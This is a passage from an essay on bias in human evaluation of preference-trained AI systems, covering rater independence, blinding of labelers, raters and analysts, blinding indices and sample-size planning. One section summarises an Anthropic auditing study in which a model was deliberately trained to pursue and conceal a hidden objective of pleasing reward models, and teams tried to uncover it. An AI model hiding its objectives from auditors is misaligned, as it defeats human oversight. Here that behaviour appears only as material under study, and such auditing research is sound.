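The choice of prompts could explain the whole difference. The Self-Instruct tasks made up 252 of the 805 prompts in the larger test. If Alpaca had tied on those and won 36% of the other 553, its overall win rate would have been 40.7% without any disagreement between authors and workers. A tie on the Self-Instruct tasks is quite plausible, because Alpaca's training data was generated from Self-Instruct's starting tasks. *AlpacaEval* also found that, for a given number of prompts, the Self-Instruct tasks were the worst of the five sources at telling models apart, so a near-tie on them is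 weaker evidence of equal quality than a near-tie on the others.

The workers also had stylistic preferences. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time and, when only one answer contained a list, chose that one 69% of the time. If Alpaca's answers were shorter or plainer than its teacher's, these preferences would have made the workers less likely to choose them.

Because the team released the workers' verdicts, anyone could calculate Alpaca's win rate on the 252 Self-Instruct tasks alone. This would remove most of the difference in prompts and make the comparison between the two groups of judges much fairer.

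*AlpacaEval*'s 26.5% is less useful for this purpose. Its developers generated new baseline answers with a higher length limit, and they warn that the results are not comparable with AlpacaFarm's. The win rate also depends heavily on the judge. For the same answers and baseline, Alpaca scored 32.3% with Claude as the judge and 45.2% with ChatGPT. Some of that spread arises because ChatGPT's judgments were less consistent than GPT-4's, and inconsistency pulls any win rate towards 50%.

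None of these evaluations was independent either. The five students who judged Alpaca were also *AlpacaFarm*'s lead authors, and all five helped create *AlpacaEval*. They deserve credit for publishing lower figures for their own model, but by then Alpaca was a baseline for newer methods, so they had less reason to want it to win.

The near-tie did not carry over to a broader test, but how much the authors' judgement contributed, if anything, is unknown.

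### What makes a rater independent

An independent rater should not have supplied any of the judgments used in training. The AlpacaFarm workers met this condition when they judged Alpaca, which was not trained on human preferences, but not when they judged the project's best model, because the same pool of workers had labeled its training data.

That model won 55% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, ahead of ChatGPT at 53%. Dubois and colleagues found this surprising and thought it was probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, while the workers preferred long ones. Preference training had made their own model's answers much longer. *AlpacaEval* later relaxed the length limit, used a different baseline and had GPT-4 judge the answers. ChatGPT then won 86% of its comparisons and the project's model won 41%, a gap that nobody would have guessed from the workers'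 verdicts.

Researchers should also not require raters to agree with them as a condition of hiring. InstructGPT screened its training labelers for such agreement, and AlpacaFarm did the same with its workers. AlpacaFarm's five student authors answered a set of comparisons, chose 25 on which most of them agreed, and hired the 16 of 34 applicants who matched their answers more than 70% of the time.

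The test did keep out careless people, since someone who guessed at random would pass only about 2% of the time. But the workers later agreed with one another on about 66% of questions, and a careful applicant who agreed with the authors that often would fail about two times in three. A better screening test would use questions with answers that can be looked up, or repeat questions to check for consistency.

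Someone without a stake in the result should review the instructions before the raters see any outputs. Dubois and colleagues asked workers to consider whether each answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which they liked better, then to decide by their own preference. These instructions don't obviously favour one system, but they don't say what to do when the more pleasant answer is the less accurate one. The team later noticed that workers often put style ahead of facts. An outside reviewer might have asked for a rule for such cases.

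Raters' pay must not depend on which answer they pick. The AlpacaFarm workers earned 25 cents per pair whatever they chose, but a worker's future income can depend on the answers even when the fee doesn't. The team stopped working with one person who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Random clicking would give the same rate, so the team had reason to be suspicious, but a general policy of dropping raters who disagree with GPT-4 would teach raters to match GPT-4's choices. A flat fee per pair also rewards speed. At the reported median of $21 an hour, the workers spent about 43 seconds on each pair, including reading the prompt and both answers.

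Finally, readers need to know how skilled the raters are. *Alpaca* gives an example in which its model names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city was the capital only until 1974. An independent rater who doesn't know this may rate the answer highly because it is clear. A team could plant a few dozen such errors among the comparisons and report how many the raters caught.

Low skill also makes a good system look worse. Suppose a rater picks the truly better answer with probability a, and the new system's answer is truly better in a share w of the pairs. If the rater's mistakes are unrelated to which system wrote the answer, the measured win rate is

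$$w_{\text{measured}} = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If the true win rate w is 70%, a rater who is right 75% of the time will report a win rate of 60%. So if the authors report 70% and outsiders report 60%, the authors may have inflated the result or the outsiders may have missed real improvements. Planted errors help distinguish these explanations. Random mistakes by raters move a win rate toward 50% but not past it, so they couldn't have turned a true tie into Alpaca's 41%.

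### Tasks that few outsiders can judge

Some outputs, such as a proof in an obscure branch of mathematics or a plan for a robot controller, need a specialist to judge them. The few people who qualify may have trained with the authors or work on a competing method. Dragioti and colleagues note that even a trial with no allegiant author may have been run by the developer's former student or colleague, which their method could not detect.

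A team can often reduce the need for specialists by splitting the question into parts, some of which non-experts can answer. For example, a non-expert can check two medical summaries against the source without being able to judge which is more useful to a surgeon. The shortage of specialists may also be less severe than authors think, judging by the 18 raters in the Tülu evaluation.

When every expert has an allegiance, a team can balance the allegiances. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes trials in which each therapy's supporters plan and supervise their own side. In preference learning, the baseline's developers could tune it, and each side could nominate half of the expert judges. The team would then report each half's verdicts separately. If the judges nominated by the baseline's developers also prefer the new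 system, allegiance is a poor explanation for its win.

Small panels can miss small differences. Six specialists with time for 50 comparisons each would produce 300 verdicts, enough to reliably detect a true win rate of 60% but not one of 55%. If only the authors are able to judge, they can still publish their verdicts, but should present them as the opinions of the system's developers.

### Evaluation by other institutions

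Another laboratory can repeat the whole evaluation. ReproHum, a project on human evaluation in language research, organises such repeats, but it first struggled to find studies to repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) could consider only 13% of the papers they examined for repetition. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws serious enough to make them doubt whether a repeat would be meaningful. Reiter (2023), a member of the team, reports in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* that most authors could not or would not give detailed information about their experiments.

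Some replications have succeeded. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of an evaluation of machine-written explanations for fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, new raters ranked one reference explanation and two from models. The results differed slightly from the originals but supported the same conclusions.

If a second team repeats a study and gets the same result, the first team's private influence on its raters probably didn't produce that result. Repeating the study can't correct a biased question or an unrepresentative set of outputs, because the second team uses the same ones. The studies that can be repeated are those whose researchers kept good records and answered emails, and these researchers may have been more careful in other ways too.

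In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model had behaved at least as well overall as its own models. A competitor's allegiance is to its own models, so its praise is more convincing than the developer's, but its criticism is less convincing. Two companies that are about to publish findings about each other may also both soften their criticism. Each company designed its own tests, which may be best at finding the faults it already knew about.

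Third-party evaluators have no model of their own to promote. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's hand-graded tests produced a verdict that none of the models' developers would have chosen to advertise. Anyone can run such tests on a public model. But a claim about preference learning usually concerns a training method, and testing it requires two models that differ only in how they were trained. Companies rarely release both. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator needs the cooperation of its developer, who can limit the evaluator's time, access and freedom to publish.

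Funding can also compromise an evaluator. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this arrangement until December 2024. FrontierMath's answers can be checked automatically, so the funding could not have biased the grading, but outsiders could no longer be sure that the test was equally unfamiliar to every company's models.

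Evaluators could avoid this by refusing all company money, but few other funders can pay for large evaluations of expensive systems. A developer could instead pay the full fee in advance and give up any right to see the results early or stop their publication. The evaluator would then be in nearly the same position as the government-funded education researchers, who also have to report disappointing results.

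## Blinding a preference study step by step

Blinding limits bias because even independent raters can find out which system the researchers built, and researchers sometimes have to do part of the work themselves. The best-known form hides the systems' names from the raters, but labelers, analysts and the people who write the instructions can also favour a system if they know which one it is.

| Role | What to hide | How to hide it |
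|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Which algorithm will learn from a label | Put outputs from both algorithms in one shuffled queue |
| Rater | Which system produced an output | Use random codes and a random order |
| Instruction writer | What each system's outputs look like | Finish the instructions before anyone generates test outputs |
| Analyst | Which system won each comparison | Scramble the verdicts until the analysis code is final |

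Someone has to keep the key that links the codes to the systems, and that person shouldn't label, rate or analyse anything. A short script can do most of the keyholder's job.

### Labelers

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares two algorithms that learn robot behaviour from preferences. The new one, also called RIME, is designed to cope with wrong labels. It ignores labels that conflict strongly with its reward model's predictions, and reverses a label if the reward model gave the labeler's choice a probability below 1 in 1,000. The older algorithm, PEBBLE, treats every label as correct.

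Five students who knew nothing about robotics taught RIME and PEBBLE to make Hopper do backflips. For each student, the researchers started a run of each algorithm at the same time. When both runs had paused for labels, the researchers pooled the pairs of clips, shuffled them and gave them to the student. Software then sent each answer back to the run that had produced the pair, so the student never knew which algorithm would learn from each answer. With 100 labels per run, RIME learned to do several flips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE.

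A biased student could have helped RIME by labeling its pairs more carefully, though not by voting for it, because both clips in a pair came from the same run. Labeling mistakes can change results a great deal. In another of the paper's experiments, a program labeled clips of a walking robot and got a fixed share wrong. PEBBLE averaged 749 points with 10% wrong labels, 490 with 20% and 230 with 30%, although individual runs varied widely. An unblinded labeler who made twice as many mistakes for one algorithm as for the other could therefore make two identical algorithms look very different. The benchmark's score wouldn't reveal the problem, because one robot really would walk better.

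Shuffling gives both algorithms labels of similar quality, but that quality can still affect the comparison. On the walking task, RIME scored 21% more than PEBBLE with 10% wrong labels and more than twice as much with 30%. A labeler who wanted RIME to win could rush through every pair. The students had no reason to rush, because the researchers told them only that the robot should learn to backflip. If the researchers had labeled the shuffled clips themselves, they would still have known that mistakes favored RIME.

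The students' choices conflicted with a handwritten reward formula for the backflip on nearly 40% of pairs. Haste may be part of the reason, since each student spent about five minutes labeling, or at most three seconds per pair. The students' idea of a good flip may also have differed from the one written into the formula.

Shuffling slows the study because each run has to wait for the other. Each student needed only about 20 minutes in total, but the delay would be more serious for training runs that last days.

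### Raters

Removing the names from the answers, as the Self-Instruct graders did, blocks only one way a rater can learn the source. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, looked for other ways in 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Therapy is hard to blind because patients know whether they are getting it and may mention it to the assessor. Blinded assessors were reported in 44 of the trials, but only 27 of those explained how they kept the assessors blinded, and 11 of the 27 described just one kind of precaution.

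Most of the leaks O'Keeffe lists are mundane. An assessor may overhear a phone call in a shared office, open the wrong file or attend a team meeting about treatment. If the other patients are on a waiting list, an assessor who sees someone arrive for a therapy session can tell that person is being treated.

Raters in a preference study can learn which system wrote an answer in several ways. A chatbot may name its developer in an answer, a file may have a name like "new_method_final", or a rater may belong to the chat channel where the team posts its results. One system's answers may also load more slowly. Random file names, restricted access and an automatic search for model names would prevent most of these leaks. Showing the answers only once both are ready would hide the difference in loading speed.

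Eleven of the trials had a way to restore blinding after a leak, usually by having a different assessor do the patient's later assessments. Two recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could rate them with the revealing parts masked. Restoring blinding is easier in a preference study because the outputs are already saved and another rater can judge them at any time.

### Instructions and materials

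A blinded rater can still be biased if the person who prepares the material knows which system produced which output. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, give the example of a committee that decides whether a patient has suffered a side effect. The committee doesn't know which treatment the patient received, but it works from a summary by a researcher who does and who may have exaggerated or downplayed some symptoms.

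In a preference study, someone has to choose which two seconds of a robot's run to show, shorten answers that don't fit on the screen and remove broken outputs. Where possible, a program should do this using a fixed rule. Otherwise, the person doing it should see the outputs labeled only with codes that don't reveal which system produced them.

The instruction writer is harder to blind, because the people who know what the system is for usually built it. The researchers could describe what users need and have an outsider turn that into instructions. Raters will also have questions, as InstructGPT's labelers did in their chat room. Whoever answers should see the same coded outputs as the rater, since a researcher who recognises the new system's answer may be tempted to decide the case in its favour.

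Kahan and colleagues also describe two trials in which full blinding was impossible. One compared two policies for giving blood transfusions to patients with internal bleeding. Each hospital followed a single policy, so all its staff knew which one it was. The researchers therefore stopped counting symptoms such as vomiting blood as evidence of further bleeding, and required a doctor to see the bleeding during an internal examination. This rule left little room for opinion, though it may have missed a very small number of bleeds in patients who were too ill to examine.

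The other trial compared treatments for fluid around the lungs, and its outcome was whether a patient needed another drainage. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space, the patient's own doctor could decide alone. In less clear cases, the doctor and a colleague who didn't know the treatment had to agree, and a blinded chief investigator settled disagreements.

The same approach would also work for robots that their makers recognise on sight. A program could count a backflip whenever the robot turned a full circle and landed on its foot, and a blinded outsider could judge the attempts that the program couldn't classify.

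### Hiding what the study hopes to find

Raters who don't know which system is which may still know what the researchers are looking for. A 2025 exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, hid that from the investigators too. One group of researchers secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, such as higher ratings for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to conceal the objective. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

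| Team's access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| Model's internals and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| The same, without one interpretability tool | Found the objective | 10 |
| Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The blinding nearly failed on the first day, when an auditor in New York solved the puzzle in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers put that auditor and everyone else who had seen the solution in one team and the rest in another. These two teams are the first two rows of the table.

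The group that had trained the model also graded the reports, so the graders were not blind. But they used specific criteria, which left less room for generosity than a general rating would have. A team had to attribute the model's behaviour to its knowledge of the invented habits and identify more than 90% of those habits.

The researchers later tested eight auditing techniques themselves, without blinding. They found searches of the training data that exposed the objective, but they couldn't tell whether someone who didn't know the answer would have thought of those searches. This is a common weakness of unblinded demonstrations, where a method can look easy to use because the person demonstrating it already knows where to look.

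Blinding also didn't show why the fastest auditor had succeeded. The auditor had entered a sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors" into a tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity. Marks and colleagues first thought the tool had revealed hidden knowledge. They then found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning also turned up the crucial documents, without looking inside the model. Further tests found cases where the tool worked and the search didn't, but the researchers said they would need more blinded experiments to be confident of the tool's value.

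A team could hide the aim of a preference study in a similar way. Suppose it has trained a chatbot to flatter people less. It could give outsiders the old and new versions under random codes and ask them to describe any differences. If they mention unprompted that one version flatters less, that is stronger evidence than if the team had asked them which one does, because they wouldn't have known what to look for. But people answering an open question can also miss a real change, much as the fourth team missed the objective, so it works best to use ordinary comparisons as well.

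### Analysts

Once the ratings are in, an analyst has to decide which raters were careless, which outputs were broken and whether the code works. People tend to look harder for errors when they dislike a result. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) discusses this "biased debugging" in attempts to replicate social science experiments. By the time the original researchers complained about the data or the code, both sides knew whether the replication had succeeded, so neither could assess the complaints impartially.

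Particle physicists and cosmologists often avoid experimenter bias by hiding the result from themselves until the analysis is nearly finished. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) called in *Nature* for other fields to adopt this practice, known as blind analysis. A computer keeps the true results but displays them with random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels (Stanford News, 2015). In the accompanying interview, MacCoun said researchers can run more analyses after they see the true results, but they have to report these as "post-blind" and less credible.

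For example, a program could add a secret number between −10 and 10 to the new system's win rate. An analyst who saw 57% wouldn't know whether the true rate was 65% or 47%, and so couldn't tell whether a bug was helping or hurting the system.

When an analyst needs to inspect individual verdicts, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend having a data manager shuffle the outcomes and leave everything else unchanged, since a shifted total doesn't help with this. The analyst can still check whether participants understood the task, and writes the whole analysis using the shuffled data before the data manager hands over the real data.

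In a preference study, the data manager could toss a coin for each pair of outputs and, on heads, swap the winner and the loser. The new system's win rate would then be close to 50% whatever the raters had preferred. If several people judged the same pair, the manager should swap all their verdicts together to preserve the agreement between them. The analyst could still see which raters answered in two seconds or disagreed with everyone else, but not whether removing them would help the new system.

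Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen also propose showing the scrambled data and the finished code to the original authors, who could then object before anyone knows the result. In a preference study, the developers of the baseline could review them in the same way. Preregistration remains useful, but scrambled data lets a team deal fairly with problems that its plan didn't foresee. In earlier research by the same two psychologists, analysts departed from their plans less often with this kind of blinding than with preregistration.

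MacCoun acknowledges that a blinded team might not notice harm to patients, and suggests a separate monitoring team that can see everything. An AI project also needs someone in that role to stop a run that has crashed or a model that has started giving dangerous answers.

Fisher (2020), in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, argues that hiding outcomes from analysts is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a biased analysis. The argument concerns observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, and choose which differences between them to adjust for. A popular safeguard lets analysts see facts such as age and health, but not outcomes, while they make these choices. Fisher points out that an analyst who can predict the outcomes from those facts can still choose the adjustments that make the treatment look best.

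If the treatment has no real effect, Fisher shows that under certain conditions

$$\frac{\text{expected bias with outcomes hidden}}{\text{expected bias with outcomes visible}} \geq \rho$$

where ρ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the analyst could predict from the visible information. If that share is 25%, ρ is 0.5, so a dishonest analyst who can't see the outcomes can still produce at least half as much bias as one who can.

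A preference study needs less adjustment, because both systems answer the same prompts, but an analyst who can predict the verdicts can still bias the result when choosing which pairs to exclude. Suppose two systems are equally good and raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, as AlpacaFarm's workers did. The new system's answer is longer in 100 pairs and shorter in another 100, so it should win half of the 200. An analyst who can see the answers but not the verdicts excludes 40 of the pairs in which the new system's answer is shorter, on the grounds that those answers look incomplete. The new system's expected win rate rises to 53%. To prevent this, the data manager should also hide which system wrote each answer while the analyst decides on exclusions.

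According to Fisher, researchers don't need to hide outcomes because they can split the sample, using one part to choose the analysis and another to test it. A preference team could examine half of its comparisons openly, settle on an analysis and then apply it to the other half. But it mustn't look at anything in the second half beforehand, including the answers. Fisher warns that analysts who look at even the background facts in that half, supposedly to check that the groups are comparable, can tailor the analysis to them.

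### Recognising a system by its style

Removing the names doesn't help if the rater recognises the output. Clinical researchers call this functional unblinding. It can happen in a drug trial when a side effect reveals who got the drug.

Authors are especially likely to recognise their own system because they have read its answers for months and know what the training was meant to change. If training made the answers longer, they can guess that the longer answer in each pair is theirs. They may also notice frequent bullet points or a familiar opening phrase.

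Models leave recognisable traces in what they write. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a program trained to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With four sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. The lower figure may be the better guide for preference studies, which often compare two closely related models. However, preference training can change a model's style more than a difference in size does.

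*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also concludes that it is relatively easy to identify which model wrote a text. The models differed in vocabulary and style even when given the same instructions.

These results are for software, which can pick up patterns that people don't notice. Li and colleagues' model judges, for instance, couldn't recognise their own students' work, although a small program could. Because a program's accuracy doesn't show how often a human rater would recognise a system, a team has to test its own raters.

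### Asking raters to guess

When the judging is over, the team can show raters some of the pairs again and ask which output came from the new system, with "don't know" as an option. A simple blinding index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{don't know}}$$

Suppose that out of 200 responses, 120 are right, 50 are wrong and 30 are "don't know". The index is (120 − 50) / 200, or 0.35. Random guessing would give an index near 0, and identifying the new system every time would give 1. The team would expect 0.35 if raters recognised the system in 70 pairs, guessed on another 100 and were right half the time, and gave no guess on the remaining 30. If the responses are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.47, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

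If raters see one output at a time, the team should calculate the index separately for each system. A rater who attributes every output to the new system would score 1 on the new system's outputs and −1 on the baseline's. Someone who saw only the first score would wrongly conclude that this rater could recognise the new system perfectly, when the rater hasn't recognised anything.

Clinical researchers disagree about what such guesses show. O'Keeffe explains that assessors may assume that patients who improved got the new treatment. Their guesses can then be right because the treatment works, even if nothing revealed who had received it.

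The result in the example above could have arisen in the same way. If raters assume that the new system is better, they will guess that it wrote whichever answer they preferred. If they preferred the new system's answer in 120 of the 170 pairs on which they made a guess, the index would be 0.35 even if no one recognised the system's style. A high index is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the blinding failed.

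The team can look at the pairs in which a rater preferred the baseline's answer. Raters who always guess that their preferred answer came from the new system would get all of these wrong. If raters still identify the new system more often than chance, something other than their preference must have revealed it.

If raters' guesses about which answer came from the new system match their verdicts, the result is hard to interpret. Raters may guess that the answer they preferred is the new system's, or they may first decide which answer is the new system's and then judge it more kindly. Asking for the guess before the verdict would settle the order, but it would also make raters think about the source when they should be ignoring it. A separate group could guess without judging quality, though its members would need to be as familiar with the systems as the real raters.

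O'Keeffe suggests that it may be better to rely on assessors' reports of having learned the treatment than on their guesses. Five of the trials in the review recorded only such reports, four used only guesses and three used both. A preference team could add a button labelled "I think I know which system this is", with a space for the reason. "It mentioned its developer" is clear evidence of a leak, but "it was the better answer" is not. However, raters may not notice or admit that they have recognised a system.

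### What style matching costs

A team can also try to make the outputs look alike by removing formatting, limiting their length or having another model rewrite both answers. This may hide the source, but it can remove part of what the team wants to measure. If preference training has trained a chatbot to lay out instructions in clear steps, turning its answers into plain paragraphs removes that improvement. A model that rewrites answers can also introduce errors or shift the answers toward its own style.

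Length limits can also distort a comparison, as probably happened when AlpacaFarm told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Applying the same limit to both systems is fairer, but it still hurts the system that makes better use of longer answers.

Matching the style of answers also doesn't fully hide their source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, the program was still highly accurate when the researchers told the models to write answers of similar length and format. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites studies in which a text's origin was still detectable after paraphrasing or translation.

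If a team matches the style, it should report the win rate with and without matching. Suppose the new system wins 65% of the original comparisons and 56% of the matched ones. The nine-point difference could come from raters who like the system's style, from raters who recognised the system and favoured it, or from damage done by the rewriting. The 56% is better evidence that the content improved, but it may understate how much users would prefer the system in its original style.

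For most studies, it is simpler to leave the style unchanged and use raters who have never seen either system. After a few dozen pairs, they may notice that one kind of answer is longer and more cautious, but they won't know whether it comes from the new system or the baseline, so they can't favour the researchers' system. Adding answers from a few other models would make the systems harder to tell apart. These raters may still share the labelers' taste, which blinding can't remove.

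## An experiment that would measure the inflation

No published study seems to have varied whether authors or outsiders supply the labels and judge the result within one preference-learning project. None seems to have randomly assigned the human judges of a trained system to blinded and unblinded groups. Agreement rates measure how often authors and hired workers choose the same output, but not how much a win rate changes when authors do the labeling and judging. A few studies include parts of such an experiment.

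### The nearest existing studies

Dubois and colleagues trained a chatbot on preferences from language models that imitated 13 different annotators. When the same models judged the chatbot, training raised its win rate from 37% to 47%. When crowd workers judged it, its win rate went from 44% to 43%. The gain appeared only when the judges had also supplied the labels. But language models and people probably differ more in what they like than authors and crowd workers do, so this result is only weak evidence of how large the effect is among people.

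*Uni-RLHF* (2024) comes close to supplying the outside labels that Kim and colleagues lacked. About 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics research compared clips, and the team used their answers to train an older kind of reward model and one like Kim and colleagues'. In Kim and colleagues' mazes, the new model's lead over the older one was 14 points larger with their own labels than with a program's. In *Uni-RLHF*, replacing a program's labels with the crowd workers' changed the lead by +1, −3 or +8 points, depending on which of three standard algorithms trained the robots. These results fit the suspicion that Kim and colleagues' labels suited their own theory, but they are weak evidence because the two projects differed in other ways and each *Uni-RLHF* score averages only three runs.

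The crowd workers weren't fully independent either. *Uni-RLHF* gave them five worked examples and discarded labels that fell short on questions the authors had answered. On one driving task, this raised the workers' agreement with the authors to 98%, so their labels may have partly reflected the authors' taste.

Experiments on blinding have used judges other than the researchers who built the system. When Ansari and colleagues showed model judges the models' names, the judges' self-preference barely changed. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), by contrast, true labels raised the share of Claude's votes for its own texts from 47% to 60%. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), some human readers, chosen at random, were told how a writer had used AI, but they had no stake in the texts.

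In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three co-authors and ten outsiders judged pairs of research papers, one written by a person and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. There were only 15 pairs, each judged twice, and the team had picked pairs on which model reviewers most favoured the machine-written paper. Thirty judgements on pairs selected this way are too few to compare co-authors with outsiders.

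### The design

Suppose a team has a new training method and a baseline chatbot. It trains one system on 1,000 labels from its authors and another on 1,000 labels from outsiders, with the same prompts, settings and number of training runs. Authors and held-out raters then compare each system with the baseline. The team randomly assigns the people in each group to judge either blinded or unblinded.

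Unblinded judges see which answer came from the new method, but nobody learns whose labels trained a system, because authors might favour the system trained on their own labels. The held-out raters should come from a different source than the outside labelers. If both groups liked copied sentences, for example, the system trained on outsiders' labels would have an unfair advantage.

The experiment produces eight win rates. These are invented:

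| Judges | System trained on authors' labels | System trained on outsiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out raters, blinded | 56% | 54% |
| Held-out raters, unblinded | 57% | 55% |
| Authors, blinded | 63% | 55% |
| Authors, unblinded | 70% | 62% |

The top row shows whether authors give better labels. Blinded held-out raters rate the system trained on authors' labels 2 points higher. A team could reasonably cite this real improvement to defend self-labeling.

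Blinded authors see a gap of 8 points between the same two systems. Better labels explain 2 of them, so shared taste accounts for the rest:

$$(63 - 55) - (56 - 54) = 6$$

The team compares the authors' two rows to isolate the effect of knowing the source. Authors who know which answer is theirs give the new method 7 more points than authors who don't. Held-out raters give it 1 more point when they know the source, perhaps because people expect something new to be better. So about 6 of the 7 points come from being an author.

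A team that did both the labeling and the judging itself, without blinding, would report a win rate of 70% for a system that blinded outsiders put at 56%. Of the 14 points of inflation, 7 come from knowing the source and 6 from shared taste. The last point arises because the authors like the new method slightly more than outsiders do, regardless of who labeled for it (55% against 54%).

In this calculation, a difference in skill between authors and held-out raters can look like shared taste. Suppose the two systems truly beat the baseline in 70% and 60% of pairs, and nobody has any special taste. Authors who pick the better answer 95% of the time would measure 68% and 59%, a gap of 9 points. Held-out raters who are right 75% of the time would measure 60% and 55%, a gap of 5. The calculation would then report 4 points of shared taste that don't exist. Planted errors would show how much the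 groups differ in skill. If authors preferred the system trained on their own labels while outsiders preferred the other one, that would be evidence of shared taste, because random mistakes shrink a gap without reversing it.

The team should register the plan beforehand and afterwards ask the blinded authors to guess the source. If the authors recognised their method by its style, the measured effect of knowing the source will be too small.

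### How many comparisons it takes

The average bias in the medical trials would turn a tie into a win rate of about 58.5%. To tell that from 50% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.585 \times 0.415\,]}{(0.585 - 0.5)^2} \approx 535$$

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a shortcut for the number of judgements needed to compare one win rate with a fixed 50%. For 90% power, it is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, or 364 judgements here. This experiment needs about 717 per group for the same power, because it compares two measured win rates and both contain error. Lee also warns that an inconclusive preference test often means too few judgements rather than equally good systems. If a small experiment found no inflation, it too might have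 had too few judgements to detect it.

The 535 comparisons have to be independent, but one rater's verdicts resemble each other. A rater who likes the new method's style will tend to choose it again and again. The usual correction, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* sets out, multiplies the sample by a design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

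Here m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts from the same rater. With 50 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 1,850 comparisons instead of 535, which takes 37 raters. If each rater did only 20, about 1,040 comparisons per group would be enough, but they would take 52 or 53 raters.

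The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. In education research it typically lies between 0.01 and 0.10, which would put the requirement between about 800 and 3,160. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that language papers rarely report how much their raters vary, so a team would have to estimate the correlation from a pilot.

A study that ignores how its ratings are grouped can collect too few of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of social media comments, collected in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a planted difference from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others.

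Shared taste is harder to detect than knowledge of the source, because the calculation combines the errors of four win rates instead of two. Detecting an 8.5-point effect takes about 1,070 independent comparisons for each win rate, or 4,280 in all. That is four times the total for knowledge of the source, the same factor that *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, gives for effects of this kind. Detecting the 6-point effect in the invented table would take twice as many comparisons. Having every judge rate both systems reduces the number needed somewhat, because a general liking for the new method then cancels out.

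### Why authors are the weak point

A team can't add authors to the experiment the way it could hire 37 more raters. Suppose a paper has six authors and three are blinded. However many comparisons each person makes, a group of k people provides no more information than k/ρ independent comparisons, which is 60 for three authors when ρ = 0.05. The experiment could then reliably detect an increase from 50% only if the rate rose to about 74% or higher.

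*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same problem in a trial of support for breastfeeding. The trial had 20 midwifery teams in each arm and aimed to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of mothers breastfeeding. If the correlation within teams was 0.07, no number of mothers would have been enough. Under the paper's feasibility test, the number of clusters per arm must exceed the correlation times the sample size each arm would need if observations were independent. For the preference experiment, that is 0.05 × 535 = 26.75, so each group needs at least 27 authors, however many judgments each author makes.

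Several projects could pool their authors. Thirteen teams of six would supply 39 blinded and 39 unblinded authors, which is enough if each author makes 50 comparisons per system. The analysis would compare blinded with unblinded authors within each team and then average the differences, so that a strong method in one project wouldn't be mistaken for bias. The pooled data would also show how much the bias varies between teams.

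Pooling matters even more for shared taste. If six coauthors of one paper all share a taste, it counts as a single observation because they are one team. Thirteen teams is still a small number for the standard formulas. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests calculating power by simulation in such cases, or adding clusters. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a listening test that ended up with 106 participants and 3,180 judgements, so studies of nearly this size are feasible with ordinary listeners.

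A single team could still measure its own bias by having every author judge one batch blinded and a later batch unblinded. Comparing the two batches cancels out any leaning an author shows in both, and about 90 comparisons per batch from each of six authors might be enough. The blinded batch has to come first, because seeing the names would teach authors to recognise the style. Held-out raters should judge the batches in the same order, to show how much verdicts change through practice or boredom alone. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* cautions that the correlation between judgements can depend on how far apart in time they are, so the calculation may need more than one value for it. The result would apply only to those six authors.

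### What it would cost

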